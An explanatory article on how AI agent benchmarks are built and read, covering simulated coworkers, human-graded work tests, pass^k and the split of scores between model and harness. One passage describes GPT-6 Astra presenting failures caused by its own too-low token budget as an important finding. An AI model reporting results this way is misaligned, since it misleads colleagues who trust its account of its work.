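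In SWE-CoWork, a single model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar test with 100 one-day tasks, warns that simulated coworkers may be more cooperative or more patient than people. Real colleagues may stop replying if they get the same question three times, but they may also volunteer information to a new hire they like, so it is not obvious whether simulating them makes scores too high or too low.

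How researchers choose and grade tasks also affects the score. *CoworkerBench* kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, which removes the easy ones and may favour models that weren't used to select them. One language model grades every check. In the runs that people reviewed, it erred by being too lenient, so the published pass rates may be too high.

### When people judge the result

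Automated grading covers only what someone thought to test. In 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. Reviewers then assessed the passing code as a maintainer would and found none of it ready to merge. The code often did what the task required, but it lacked its own tests or documentation, or was badly written by the project's standards.

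That model is long out of date and 18 tasks is a small sample, so the size of the gap today could be quite different. The reasons for the gap remain, though, and some of them concern context rather than skill. Experienced contributors know conventions that aren't written down anywhere in the project, and an agent that breaks one may be no worse a programmer than a new employee on their first day.

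Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used human judgement to test AI models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a rubric listing the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's output. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

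In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so that index doesn't reflect their 17-point difference on Epoch's own work.

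An 82% score doesn't mean that Epoch saves 82% of the labour, because somebody still has to find and fix the faults, and the points a model misses may be the hard ones. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Its report could have earned credit for a tidy experiment and clear writing and still have done more harm than good to a colleague who trusted it.

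Lack of access is a poor explanation for that mistake, because GPT-6 Astra chose the token budget itself and could see the results. It is also a poor explanation for Fable 5.1's graphic, which was too cluttered to communicate anything well even though the model had received many examples of Epoch's style. In November, models doing research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. A harness that required a second draft might help with the second problem.

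Epoch's averages also leave out work that AI already does well. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the average could stay at 65% for years while agents take over more of the work.

### Freelance projects and professional documents

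Two older tests draw on a wider range of jobs. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. An agent gets the brief and input files that the original freelancer had, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In OpenAI's GDPval, a model gets a written request and reference files, such as spreadsheets, and has to produce the finished work. Professionals in the relevant occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The model gets one attempt and can't ask questions.

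Both tests include the necessary information in the files, which removes the part of the job that often went wrong in SWE-CoWork. Failures are then more likely to come from the model or from tools that cannot produce the kind of file the client wants.

Old results from the Remote Labor Index still circulate. According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. The comment also states that 45.6% of failures were below professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. These figures date from 2025 and are a poor guide to present agents. By November 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) described AI as able to complete entire remote-work projects unassisted.

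GDPval's first results, also from autumn 2025, looked far better. The judges rated the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in nearly half of the tasks. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the Remote Labor Index's projects are bigger, and many require video, 3D models or other files that agents of the time handled badly.

The choice of jobs is also open to dispute. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval picks fields by their share of the economy. They argue that the most advanced models will matter most in a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their benchmark covers 11 such fields with 206 tasks and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking the best models, but an estate agent deciding whether to buy a model would learn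 more from GDPval because it is broader.

### Models entered with a named harness

Most of these results are listed under a model's name, although an agent produced them. Terminal-Bench-Science, a test led by researchers at Stanford University, lists a harness beside every model. Scientists contributed its tasks from their own research, including data analysis, simulation and theorem proving. Programs check the files the agent leaves behind. Reviewers accepted 70 of 920 proposed tasks. They rejected tasks that leading agents already solved easily, which partly explains the low scores.

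Each agent had three tries at every task. The first release gave these results, for models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Harness | Share of runs that resolved the task |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 30.0%, Claude Fable 5 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 10.5%, GLM 5.3 8.1%, Kimi K3 7.1% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%, GPT-5.6 Terra 8.6%, GPT-5.6 Luna 3.3% |
| Grok Build | Grok 4.6 7.1% |

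Five models ran in the same harness, Claude Code, and scored from 7.1% to 30.0%. The shared harness cannot by itself explain the differences between their scores, but it may have widened them. Anthropic makes Claude Code and has a strong incentive to tune it to its own models, while GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 come from other companies and might do better in a different harness.

Comparisons between rows are weaker because the harness is a confound. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.6 points, but nobody ran Opus 5 in Codex or Sol in Claude Code, so the table can't show which model is better at science.

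Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) also names the harness each model used. Its ten tasks come from private code that the company licensed from working businesses, so no model could have seen the solutions online. The tasks involve work such as billing, taxes and moving customers between systems, and the agent has to learn each business's own rules from its code. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness in 640 runs, or eight runs per task for each combination if it divided them evenly. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored highest, at 38.8%.

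### Succeeding every time

Two very different agents could both average about 39% over ten tasks. One might solve the same four tasks in every run and never solve the other six, while the other solves each task in about three runs out of eight. A business could rely on the first agent for four kinds of work but couldn't rely on the second for any.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure that separates the two in 2024, with τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test in which an agent serves simulated customers. The measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of $k$ independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. If each of $M$ tasks has $n$ runs and the agent succeeds in $c_i$ of the runs on task $i$, the estimate is

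$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeds. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs on a task, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so its pass^4 for that task is 21%. The similar-looking pass@k requires at least one success in $k$ attempts. The same agent's pass@4 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any group of four therefore includes a success. In the example above, the consistent agent has a pass^4 of 40% and the erratic one has a pass^4 of zero.

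Repetition is costly even for good agents. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time and its runs are independent, it solves the task four times running only 41% of the time:

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

This applies to one task. An agent that averages 80% across a whole benchmark will usually have a pass^4 above 41%, because tasks differ in difficulty. If it always solved half of the tasks and solved each of the others 60% of the time, its average would be 80% and its pass^4 about 56%. METR's agents usually gave the same result in all six runs of a task, so they are closer to an agent that either always solves a given task or always fails it.

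Repeated runs also help explain why an agent fails. If it solves a task in five of eight runs, it must have had the files and permissions it needed in those runs, so missing access can't explain the three failures unless access changed between runs. If it fails every time, the task could be too hard for the model or impossible with the tools provided, and somebody has to read the transcripts to tell which.

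### Sorting failures by type

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 150 tasks in an imaginary online shop that sells computer parts. People with experience in customer support wrote the tasks, and a language model graded the results against rubrics written by people. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 61%, while Amazon's Nova 1 Pro scored 4%. The agents all had the same tools, the same standing instructions and no limit on tool calls, so this gap must come largely from the models.

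Ritchie and colleagues sorted the failures into five levels:

- **Tool use.** Asked for gold and platinum customers with urgent support tickets, Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID number.
- **Planning.** To list the buyers of a recalled product, an agent had to look up the product's ID and then search the orders. Two models skipped the first step and put the product's name where the ID should go.
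- **Adaptability.** Three models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs", and told the customer that the shop didn't stock it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the empty result suspicious and searched by product name.
- **Groundedness.** Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025.
- **Common sense.** A customer wrote that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim", so that the agent could find her. GPT-5 tried to change the name on the account.

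Weaker models failed mostly at tool use and planning, and stronger ones at groundedness and common sense. The study gives examples but doesn't count the failures at each level, so the pattern is based on the researchers' reading of the transcripts. Part of the pattern also follows from the order of the steps, since a model that can't search for a customer never gets far enough to misunderstand her.

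The types help distinguish a weak model from poor access. When an agent has the right tool and puts the wrong value in it, more permissions won't help. The brand name failure involved both the model and the tool. A search tool that ignored spaces would have prevented it for all three models, raising their scores with no change to the models. But Sonnet 4.5 coped with the tool as it was, and that ability would probably carry over to other badly designed tools, which are common in most companies.

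Common sense is the hardest type to judge, because what gets called common sense may be information nobody gave the agent. Ritchie and colleagues, for example, count knowing that "returns" include replacements as common sense. But a shop could just as well define returns as refunds only, and it would explain its rule to new staff. An agent that sorts the tickets wrongly may not have been told the rule. Evaluators can check this with the method Lei and colleagues used, adding the missing information to the instructions and running the task again.

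## When a score can be credited to the model

Terminal-Bench-Science couldn't show whether Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better at science, because each model ran only in its own maker's harness. Running both models in both harnesses would have provided the missing comparison. If Opus 5 had then won by a similar margin in each harness, its lead could be credited to the model. If each model had won only in its own maker's harness, neither could be called better in general.

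### Splitting a score into parts

Zhang and colleagues write $B(M,H)$ for the benchmark score of model $M$ in harness $H$. When researchers run every model in every harness, each score in the resulting grid is the sum of four numbers:

$$B(M,H) = \mu + \alpha_M + \beta_H + \gamma_{MH}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole grid, $\alpha_M$ is how far the model's own average lies above or below it, and $\beta_H$ is the same for the harness. The remainder, $\gamma_{MH}$, is the interaction. If it is zero everywhere, a better harness adds the same number of points to every model, and the gap between two models is the same in every harness. The variance of the scores splits the same way, because the cross terms cancel in a full grid:

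$$\text{Var}(B) = \text{Var}(\alpha) + \text{Var}(\beta) + \text{Var}(\gamma)$$

Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They built three harnesses. The minimal one kept the full history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one summarised old steps, showed the model fewer tools and retried after failures. The full one also checked the agent's work at each step, watched for repeated actions and could roll back to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

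| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The harness averages lie 4.94 points below, 0.11 below and 5.06 above the overall average, and the model averages lie 0.06 above, 0.89 above and 0.94 below it. In squared percentage points, the two variances are

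$$\text{Var}(\beta) = \frac{4.94^2 + 0.11^2 + 5.06^2}{3} \approx 16.7, \qquad \text{Var}(\alpha) = \frac{0.06^2 + 0.89^2 + 0.94^2}{3} \approx 0.56$$

The interaction between model and harness accounts for another 1.8. The largest part of it comes from GLM-5.1 in the full harness, which scored 65.5, compared with the 63.2 predicted from the averages alone. The harness accounts for 88% of the variance, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

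The paper's own summary uses different figures. Zhang and colleagues took the variance across harnesses for each model and averaged the three results, which gave 18.48. Doing the same across models for each harness gave 2.37, and they report the ratio, 7.8. Both averages contain the interaction:

$$16.67 + 1.81 = 18.48, \qquad 0.56 + 1.81 = 2.37$$

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) proved in *MedicalHarness* that this happens in every full grid. The interaction adds the same amount to both averages, so it moves their ratio closer to one without changing which is larger. Without the interaction, the ratio in this grid is about 30. Three-quarters of the 2.37 that looks like the model's contribution is interaction.

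### How far the result generalises

Zhang and colleagues use this grid and public leaderboards to argue for what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. They expect that, on long tasks and among leading models of comparable ability, the choice of harness affects scores about as much as the choice of model, and often more. They say a grid of comparable models on long tasks would refute the thesis if scores varied more across models than across harnesses.

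Their own grid is a weak test because they picked the three models for their similar scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and designed the three harnesses to be different. This made a small model variance and a large harness variance likely from the start. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every harness would have raised the model's share of the variance from 3% to about 81%. Leaving out the minimal harness would have cut the harness variance from 16.7 to 6.7.

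The differences between the models may also be noise. Repeating a run changed no score by more than one point, but a different set of 100 tasks could have changed the models' ranking. If two models had different results on 15 of the 100 tasks, the gap between them would have a standard error of nearly four points. All but one of the gaps between models in the same harness are three points or less. The evidence for a harness effect is stronger, because moving from the minimal to the full harness raised all three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points.

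Zhang and colleagues also count ranking reversals, where two models swap places when the harness changes. They found six in nine comparisons and take this as evidence that model and harness interact. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts. If the models were equally good and chance decided every gap, the expected number of reversals would be 4.5, so six is unremarkable.

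The word "comparable" is also a problem. Models are usually judged comparable because they have similar scores, and choosing models with similar scores guarantees that the variance across them is small. Zhang and colleagues concede that their definition is informal and relies on leaderboards that the harness also affects.

### Larger grids

Other groups have since run bigger grids with a wider range of models. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) crossed five models with four harnesses on several benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench, which tests everyday work at a computer's terminal. Wang and colleagues ran five smaller open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and published their own calculation of the shares.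 The same arithmetic as above gives the shares for the other grids.

| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3% | 88% | 9% | not separated |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Yao and colleagues, office and software tasks | 51% | 11% | 38% | not separated |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% | not separated |
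| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench | 33% | 30% | 37% | not separated |

The model has a larger share than the harness in every grid except the first. The difference is small on TUA-Bench, where the models' average scores were seven points apart. On Terminal-Bench 4, the models' averages ranged from 7% to 54%, and the harness's share was close to zero.

Even within one experiment, the choice of models can determine whether scores vary more across harnesses or across models. One of Wang and colleagues' four sets of tasks requires an agent to find facts in a patient history too long for its context window. On those tasks, the average variance across harnesses was 0.64 times the variance across models when all five models were included, but 1.45 times when only their three main models were included.

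Two other studies fit this pattern, with opposite results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks, adjusting for the difficulty of each, and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. That ratio depends partly on which models were included, because a very weak or very strong model widens the range. On *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11 points, while replacing HY4 with either of two similar models in a fixed harness changed the score by only five or six.

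The thesis is therefore valid as a warning about close scores. When two models ran in different harnesses and scored within a few points of each other, their order is nearly meaningless. But the general claim that harnesses matter more than models does not hold on most of the available grids.

The interaction is harder to judge. In a grid with one run per cell, the interaction term includes noise that can't be separated out. One very poor combination can also inflate it. In Yao and colleagues' grid, the small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another. Without Qwen, the interaction's share falls from 38% to 17%.

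Yao and colleagues also chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then compared those choices with a single shared harness on the remaining tasks. Matching harnesses to models changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Avoiding bad combinations of model and harness seems to matter more than finding the best one.

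Among strong models, however, the interaction can be large. In the Terminal-Bench 4 grid with only its three best models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3, the interaction's share rises to 41%, close to the model's 48%. About 90% of it comes from Claude and GPT-6 Astra, in nearly equal parts, because they did best in different harnesses. Claude solved 36 of the 63 tasks in OpenHands but only 19 in PI, a much leaner harness, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but the 24-task swing between the two harnesses is much harder to explain that way.

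### Who makes the decisions

A variance split shows how much scores change when the model changes, but not whether the test measures what it is meant to. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than the three-by-three grid, addresses this problem by examining which decisions the harness leaves to the model.

A score $S(m,c,j)$ depends on the model $m$, the harness $c$ and the scorer $j$. Suppose a benchmark claims to measure how well agents recover from network failures, but its harness automatically repeats every failed request. A model that would have given up at the first error then gets the same score as one that would have kept trying. Similarly, if the scorer checks only that the final report has the right format, a model that invents the data can get full marks.

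When both faults are present, any two models that fill in the harness's templates equally well get the same score, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish them. This happened in the group's own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where a script with no language model scored within a point of two frontier models.

A score supports a claim about the model only if two conditions hold. The scorer must give better work a higher score, and the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure must be among those the model makes:

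$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues add that a benchmark can compare models on a decision only if the models' choices vary and affect the result. If every model always retries, or if retrying makes no difference to the result, running the benchmark more times won't make the comparison possible.

The condition depends on the claim, so the same harness can suit one purpose but not another. In the password example, the harness might run the tests automatically and keep the task from ending until they pass. The score could still show how well the model finds the cause of a fault, but not whether the model checks its own work.

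When the condition fails, the benchmark's designers can either give the decisions back to the model, for example by turning off automatic retries, or leave the harness alone and present the number as the score of a whole system. Relabelling is easy and often the more sensible choice, since a company that deploys an agent will want automatic retries anyway. Giving decisions back can also create new problems. If a model has to copy out hundreds of records because the harness no longer does it, a low score may reflect the model's output limit more than its judgement.

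τ-bench, the customer-service test, illustrates the second repair. Its scorer compares the final state of a database with the correct one, and it rejected the deliberately corrupted answers that the group fed it. But switching between the four harnesses that come with τ-bench moved the same model's score by up to 27 percentage points, so the group would accept its scores only as measures of a model and harness together. With 15 tasks per combination and one attempt at each, much of that 27-point difference could be noise.

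Meeting the condition still doesn't establish the model's own capability, which would have to carry over to other harnesses. Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench 4 runs came close to meeting it. Programs graded the results, and in the runs the researchers examined closely, the model itself initiated 180 of 192 responses to a failure. Yet Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 in PI. Both results reflect the models' decisions, but the harness affected which decisions they had to make and what information they had when making them. PI's shell, for instance, has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes leaves the model waiting with no error to respond to.

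### Giving the model and the harness separate abilities

Full grids are rare. Public leaderboards mostly contain scattered combinations, with one model in three harnesses and another in a single harness that nobody else used. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, proposed a way to use such incomplete data. They extended item-response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, by giving the model and the harness an ability each:

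$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ the harness's ability and $\beta_j$ the difficulty of task $j$. Two models that never shared a harness can still be compared through other models and harnesses that link them, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

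Their estimates put Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.33, the harness ForgeCode at 0.77 and Claude Code at −0.71. On a hard task with a difficulty of 3, the formula gives

$$\sigma(3.33 + 0.77 - 3) \approx 75\%, \qquad \sigma(3.33 - 0.71 - 3) \approx 41\%$$

On a task of average difficulty for SWE-bench Verified (−0.87), the same two harnesses give success rates of 99% and 97%. The gap is 34 points on the hard task and 2 on the easy one, even though the formula contains no interaction. The formula adds abilities in log-odds, and near 0% or 100% a large change in log-odds barely changes the success rate. Some of the interaction in a grid of percentages may therefore come only from the choice of scale. For example, a strong model may gain less from a good harness because it had less room to improve.

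A change of scale can't explain a true ranking reversal. Under the formula, the model with the higher $\theta_m$ has the better chance on every task in every harness. If Claude is really better than GPT in OpenHands and worse in PI, no pair of fixed abilities can describe them, and the formula needs an extra term for each combination of model and harness.

The additive version predicted well on Ge and colleagues' data. They measured accuracy by how often the formula gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, it did so 93% of the time for models and harnesses that were not paired in the data used to fit it, compared with 85% for a baseline that used only how often other agents solved each task. Its estimates of model ability had a correlation of 0.974 with estimates from runs in a single fixed harness.

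This is weaker support for additivity than it looks. Ge and colleagues also tried other formulas, including one where an agent's ability is the larger of its two parts. That formula scored 0.937, compared with 0.939 for the sum. A test that barely distinguishes such different formulas can't rule out a moderate interaction. Of the 72 harnesses in their combined analysis, 46 appeared only once. The analysis counts any interaction between such a harness and its one model as part of the harness's ability, so it can't be detected. On SWE-bench Pro and GSO, a test of making programs faster, every model ran in the same harness, so those two benchmarks provide no information about interaction.

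Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities may stop being independent as companies train models together with specialised harnesses. This will probably matter more for current agents than for those in their data, many of which used models from 2025 or earlier. The additive formula is a reasonable starting point for a quick estimate of how an untested combination will do, but a direct comparison in the same harness is a much safer way to decide which of two close models is better.

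### Whether the separation makes sense

A more basic objection is that nobody deploys a model without a harness, so dividing the credit between them is artificial. In *Position* (2026), Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues at the software company Tessl argue that a coding agent is a composite system and that benchmarks should score it as one. They extend the system beyond the harness to include the programs that assign tasks, the reviewers and customer feedback.

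They are right in the case of a company that wants to buy a finished agent. Zhang and colleagues accept this, but reply that comparing models is a different question, and that anyone who reads a benchmark as a ranking of models is asking it, whether or not the score can be used to answer it.

The model's contribution also matters in practice. A company that already has an agent may want to replace only the model, and a score measured in the new model's own harness is a poor guide to how the model will perform in the company's. Gorinova and colleagues also want separate measurements of a system's components, because a single overall score doesn't show developers what to fix. So their disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is mostly about what the headline score should measure.

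A model can't act without some harness, so its own capability can only be measured as an average over a set of harnesses. In the three-by-three grid, GPT-5.4 has the highest average over all three harnesses, but it ties with GLM-5.1 if the minimal one is left out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose which harnesses to include.

### Locked harnesses, grids and harness cards

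The locked-harness rule is the simplest remedy and needs only one set of runs per model, but the chosen harness may suit one model better than another. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked far above Claude Opus 5 if the benchmark had been locked to PI, but slightly below it if locked to OpenHands. Locking also works badly over long periods, because a harness designed around the weaknesses of one generation of models may hold back the next.

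Testing every model in every harness shows whether the models rank the same when the harness changes. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, time limits and scoring throughout. A comparison this small needs many tasks, because it has to measure how much more one model gains from a change of harness than the other, which is a difference between two differences. In their data, moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1 by 13 points and GPT-5.4 by 8.5, and 100 tasks are too few to tell whether the 4.5-point difference between those gains is real.

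Cost is the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 on model calls for the final runs of their whole grid, but harder tasks and newer models are far more expensive. Li and colleagues paid almost $20 per task to run GPT-6 Astra in DeepSeek's harness on Terminal-Bench 4, so a single cell of such a grid, one pass through the 63 tasks, cost over $1,200.

The third option is for developers to publish a description of the harness with every score. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings:

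- **Execution:** the computer environment and the limits on steps and time.
- **Tools:** which tools the model has and how they report errors.
- **Context:** what the model sees and how the harness shortens it.
- **Scheduling:** the action loop, retries and stopping rules.
- **Observability:** what the harness records.
- **Verification:** how it checks the agent's output.
- **Governance:** permissions and points where a person must approve an action.

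The card for their full harness, for instance, lists 50 steps, two minutes per step and a context of 32,000 tokens. Cards take little effort to make, and they let other researchers repeat a test. Readers can also use them to see when two scores came from different conditions, but not to work out what either score would have been under the other's conditions. A company can still try ten harnesses and publish the one that makes its model look best.

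Gorinova and colleagues suggest a less demanding compromise between a card and a grid. Developers would report the versions of the model, harness, environment and test set, and add at least one run that changes something other than the model. If that run uses a different harness, it shows how much the harness matters for that model. Developers would also need to run a competitor's model to find out whether it would gain or lose as much from the same change.

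## Experiments that keep the model and change the harness

Testing every model with every harness takes many runs, but comparing two harnesses on a single model takes only two sets of runs. Researchers have done this many times, and their results range from no detectable difference to gaps of more than 40 percentage points. The results seem to differ mostly because the researchers compared different harnesses. The largest gaps involve a harness that suited the model very badly, while two harnesses that both work well tend to give similar scores.

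### Large gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A team led from Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to test many models under the same conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, the team compared a specialised harness with its own general one. In the general harness, the model takes every action, even a web search, by writing Python code (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues).

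One of the two benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its specialised harness, SWE-agent, gives the model a custom set of commands for editing code. SWE-agent beat the general harness in 11 of 12 comparisons. The online leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the paper doesn't cover. Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the general harness. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively.

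These figures come from one run per combination, but the two gaps are too large to be luck. Each is 34 points, and with 50 tasks the standard error of such a difference is eight or nine points.

Other leaderboard results suggest that some combinations of model and harness barely worked. OpenAI's o3 solved 46% of the tasks in one harness and none in the other, and the second run cost more ($586 against $483). GPT-4.1 solved 44% in one and 2% in the other. Since o3 fixed 23 of 50 bugs in one harness, it was presumably still capable of fixing some of them in the other. It more likely failed to give its actions or answers in a form that the harness accepted. Kapoor and colleagues found obstacles of this general kind, such as crashing browsers and missing files, in roughly 40% of the failed tasks on three other benchmarks.

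Specialised harnesses aren't always better. The leaderboard's page on *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* also gives its results on GAIA, the test of web research. The model scored 74.5% with the general harness, which had halved its score on another benchmark. With Open Deep Research, a harness for research tasks, it scored 30.9% at two and a half times the cost.

Epoch AI found smaller effects on the full SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. GPT-5's gap was a third of its gap on HAL, even though the tasks came from the same benchmark. This is probably because Epoch didn't test a harness as unsuitable for GPT-5 as HAL's general one.

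### How much of the CORE-Bench gain came from grading

In December 2025 the HAL team declared the hardest version of CORE-Bench solved. The team had been using a harness called CORE-Agent, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then ran the same model in Claude Code and also found errors in the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives the score after each change:

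- In CORE-Agent, with the original grading, Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks (19 of 45).
- In Claude Code, with the same grading, it solved 78% (35 of 45).
- After the team corrected the grading of that run, its score was 95% (42 of 44).

Two-thirds of the 53-point rise came from the harness and one-third from changes to the grading. The original grading had rejected answers with tiny rounding differences and some answers based on valid readings of ambiguous questions. The team also dropped one task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online.

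This split probably gives the harness too much credit. The leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard* shows a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, although CORE-Agent may have lost points to the same errors. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later repaired the benchmark more thoroughly. They found 15 errors in its tasks, and 20 tasks with shortcuts to the answer, such as a results file that the agent could simply read. Their corrected version has 39 tasks, ten of them new. The table shows results from both versions:

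| Model | Version | CORE-Agent | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Original | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Corrected | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Corrected | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | Corrected | 51% | 95% |

The Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 ran in Codex. For Opus 4.5, the gap between harnesses fell from 36 points to eight points, a difference of three tasks. The two gaps are not fully comparable, because the tasks changed and, in the later test, Opus 4.5 had a budget for extra reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. Still, faulty tasks seem to account for much of the original gap.

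The HAL team had suggested two explanations for the jump. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written when models were weaker, might hold strong models back. Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent is evidence against the second explanation, at least as a general rule.

GPT-5.4 did far worse in CORE-Agent than in Codex. The tasks had been corrected, so grading errors can't easily explain the gap. GPT-5.4 had 19 of the 26 failures in CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.5 had seven and Opus 4.6 had none. Fourteen of the 26 were wrong calculations or reports of the wrong quantity. CORE-Agent's fault, whatever it was, hardly affected the Claude models, so the harness was a bad match for GPT-5.4 rather than bad in itself.

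### Comparisons that found little difference

People often suspect that METR's simple harnesses understate what agents can do. In February 2026, METR checked this by comparing time horizons measured in Claude Code and Codex, which their makers had optimised for their own models, with those measured in two of its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for advice, several more times to propose actions, and then again to rate the proposals, and it carries out the best one.

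METR judged the differences with a bootstrap, which involved drawing many random samples from the existing results, recalculating both time horizons for each sample, and counting how often each harness had the longer one. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance alone would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

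METR checked whether the commercial harnesses needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt, and its results in Claude Code were still improving near that limit. Raising the budget to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

The transcripts suggest why the commercial harnesses did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. Developers mostly use these products interactively, so they can respond to such an offer or reject a poor solution. METR's tasks give no credit for features that help a person work with the agent.

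METR's result is weaker evidence about small or moderate effects. Time horizons have wide confidence intervals, so the test could easily have missed a one-fifth increase from a better harness. METR also said its versions of the two commercial harnesses were rough and that better prompts might help them moderately. And it tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the variant OpenAI trained for coding, which might use the harness better.

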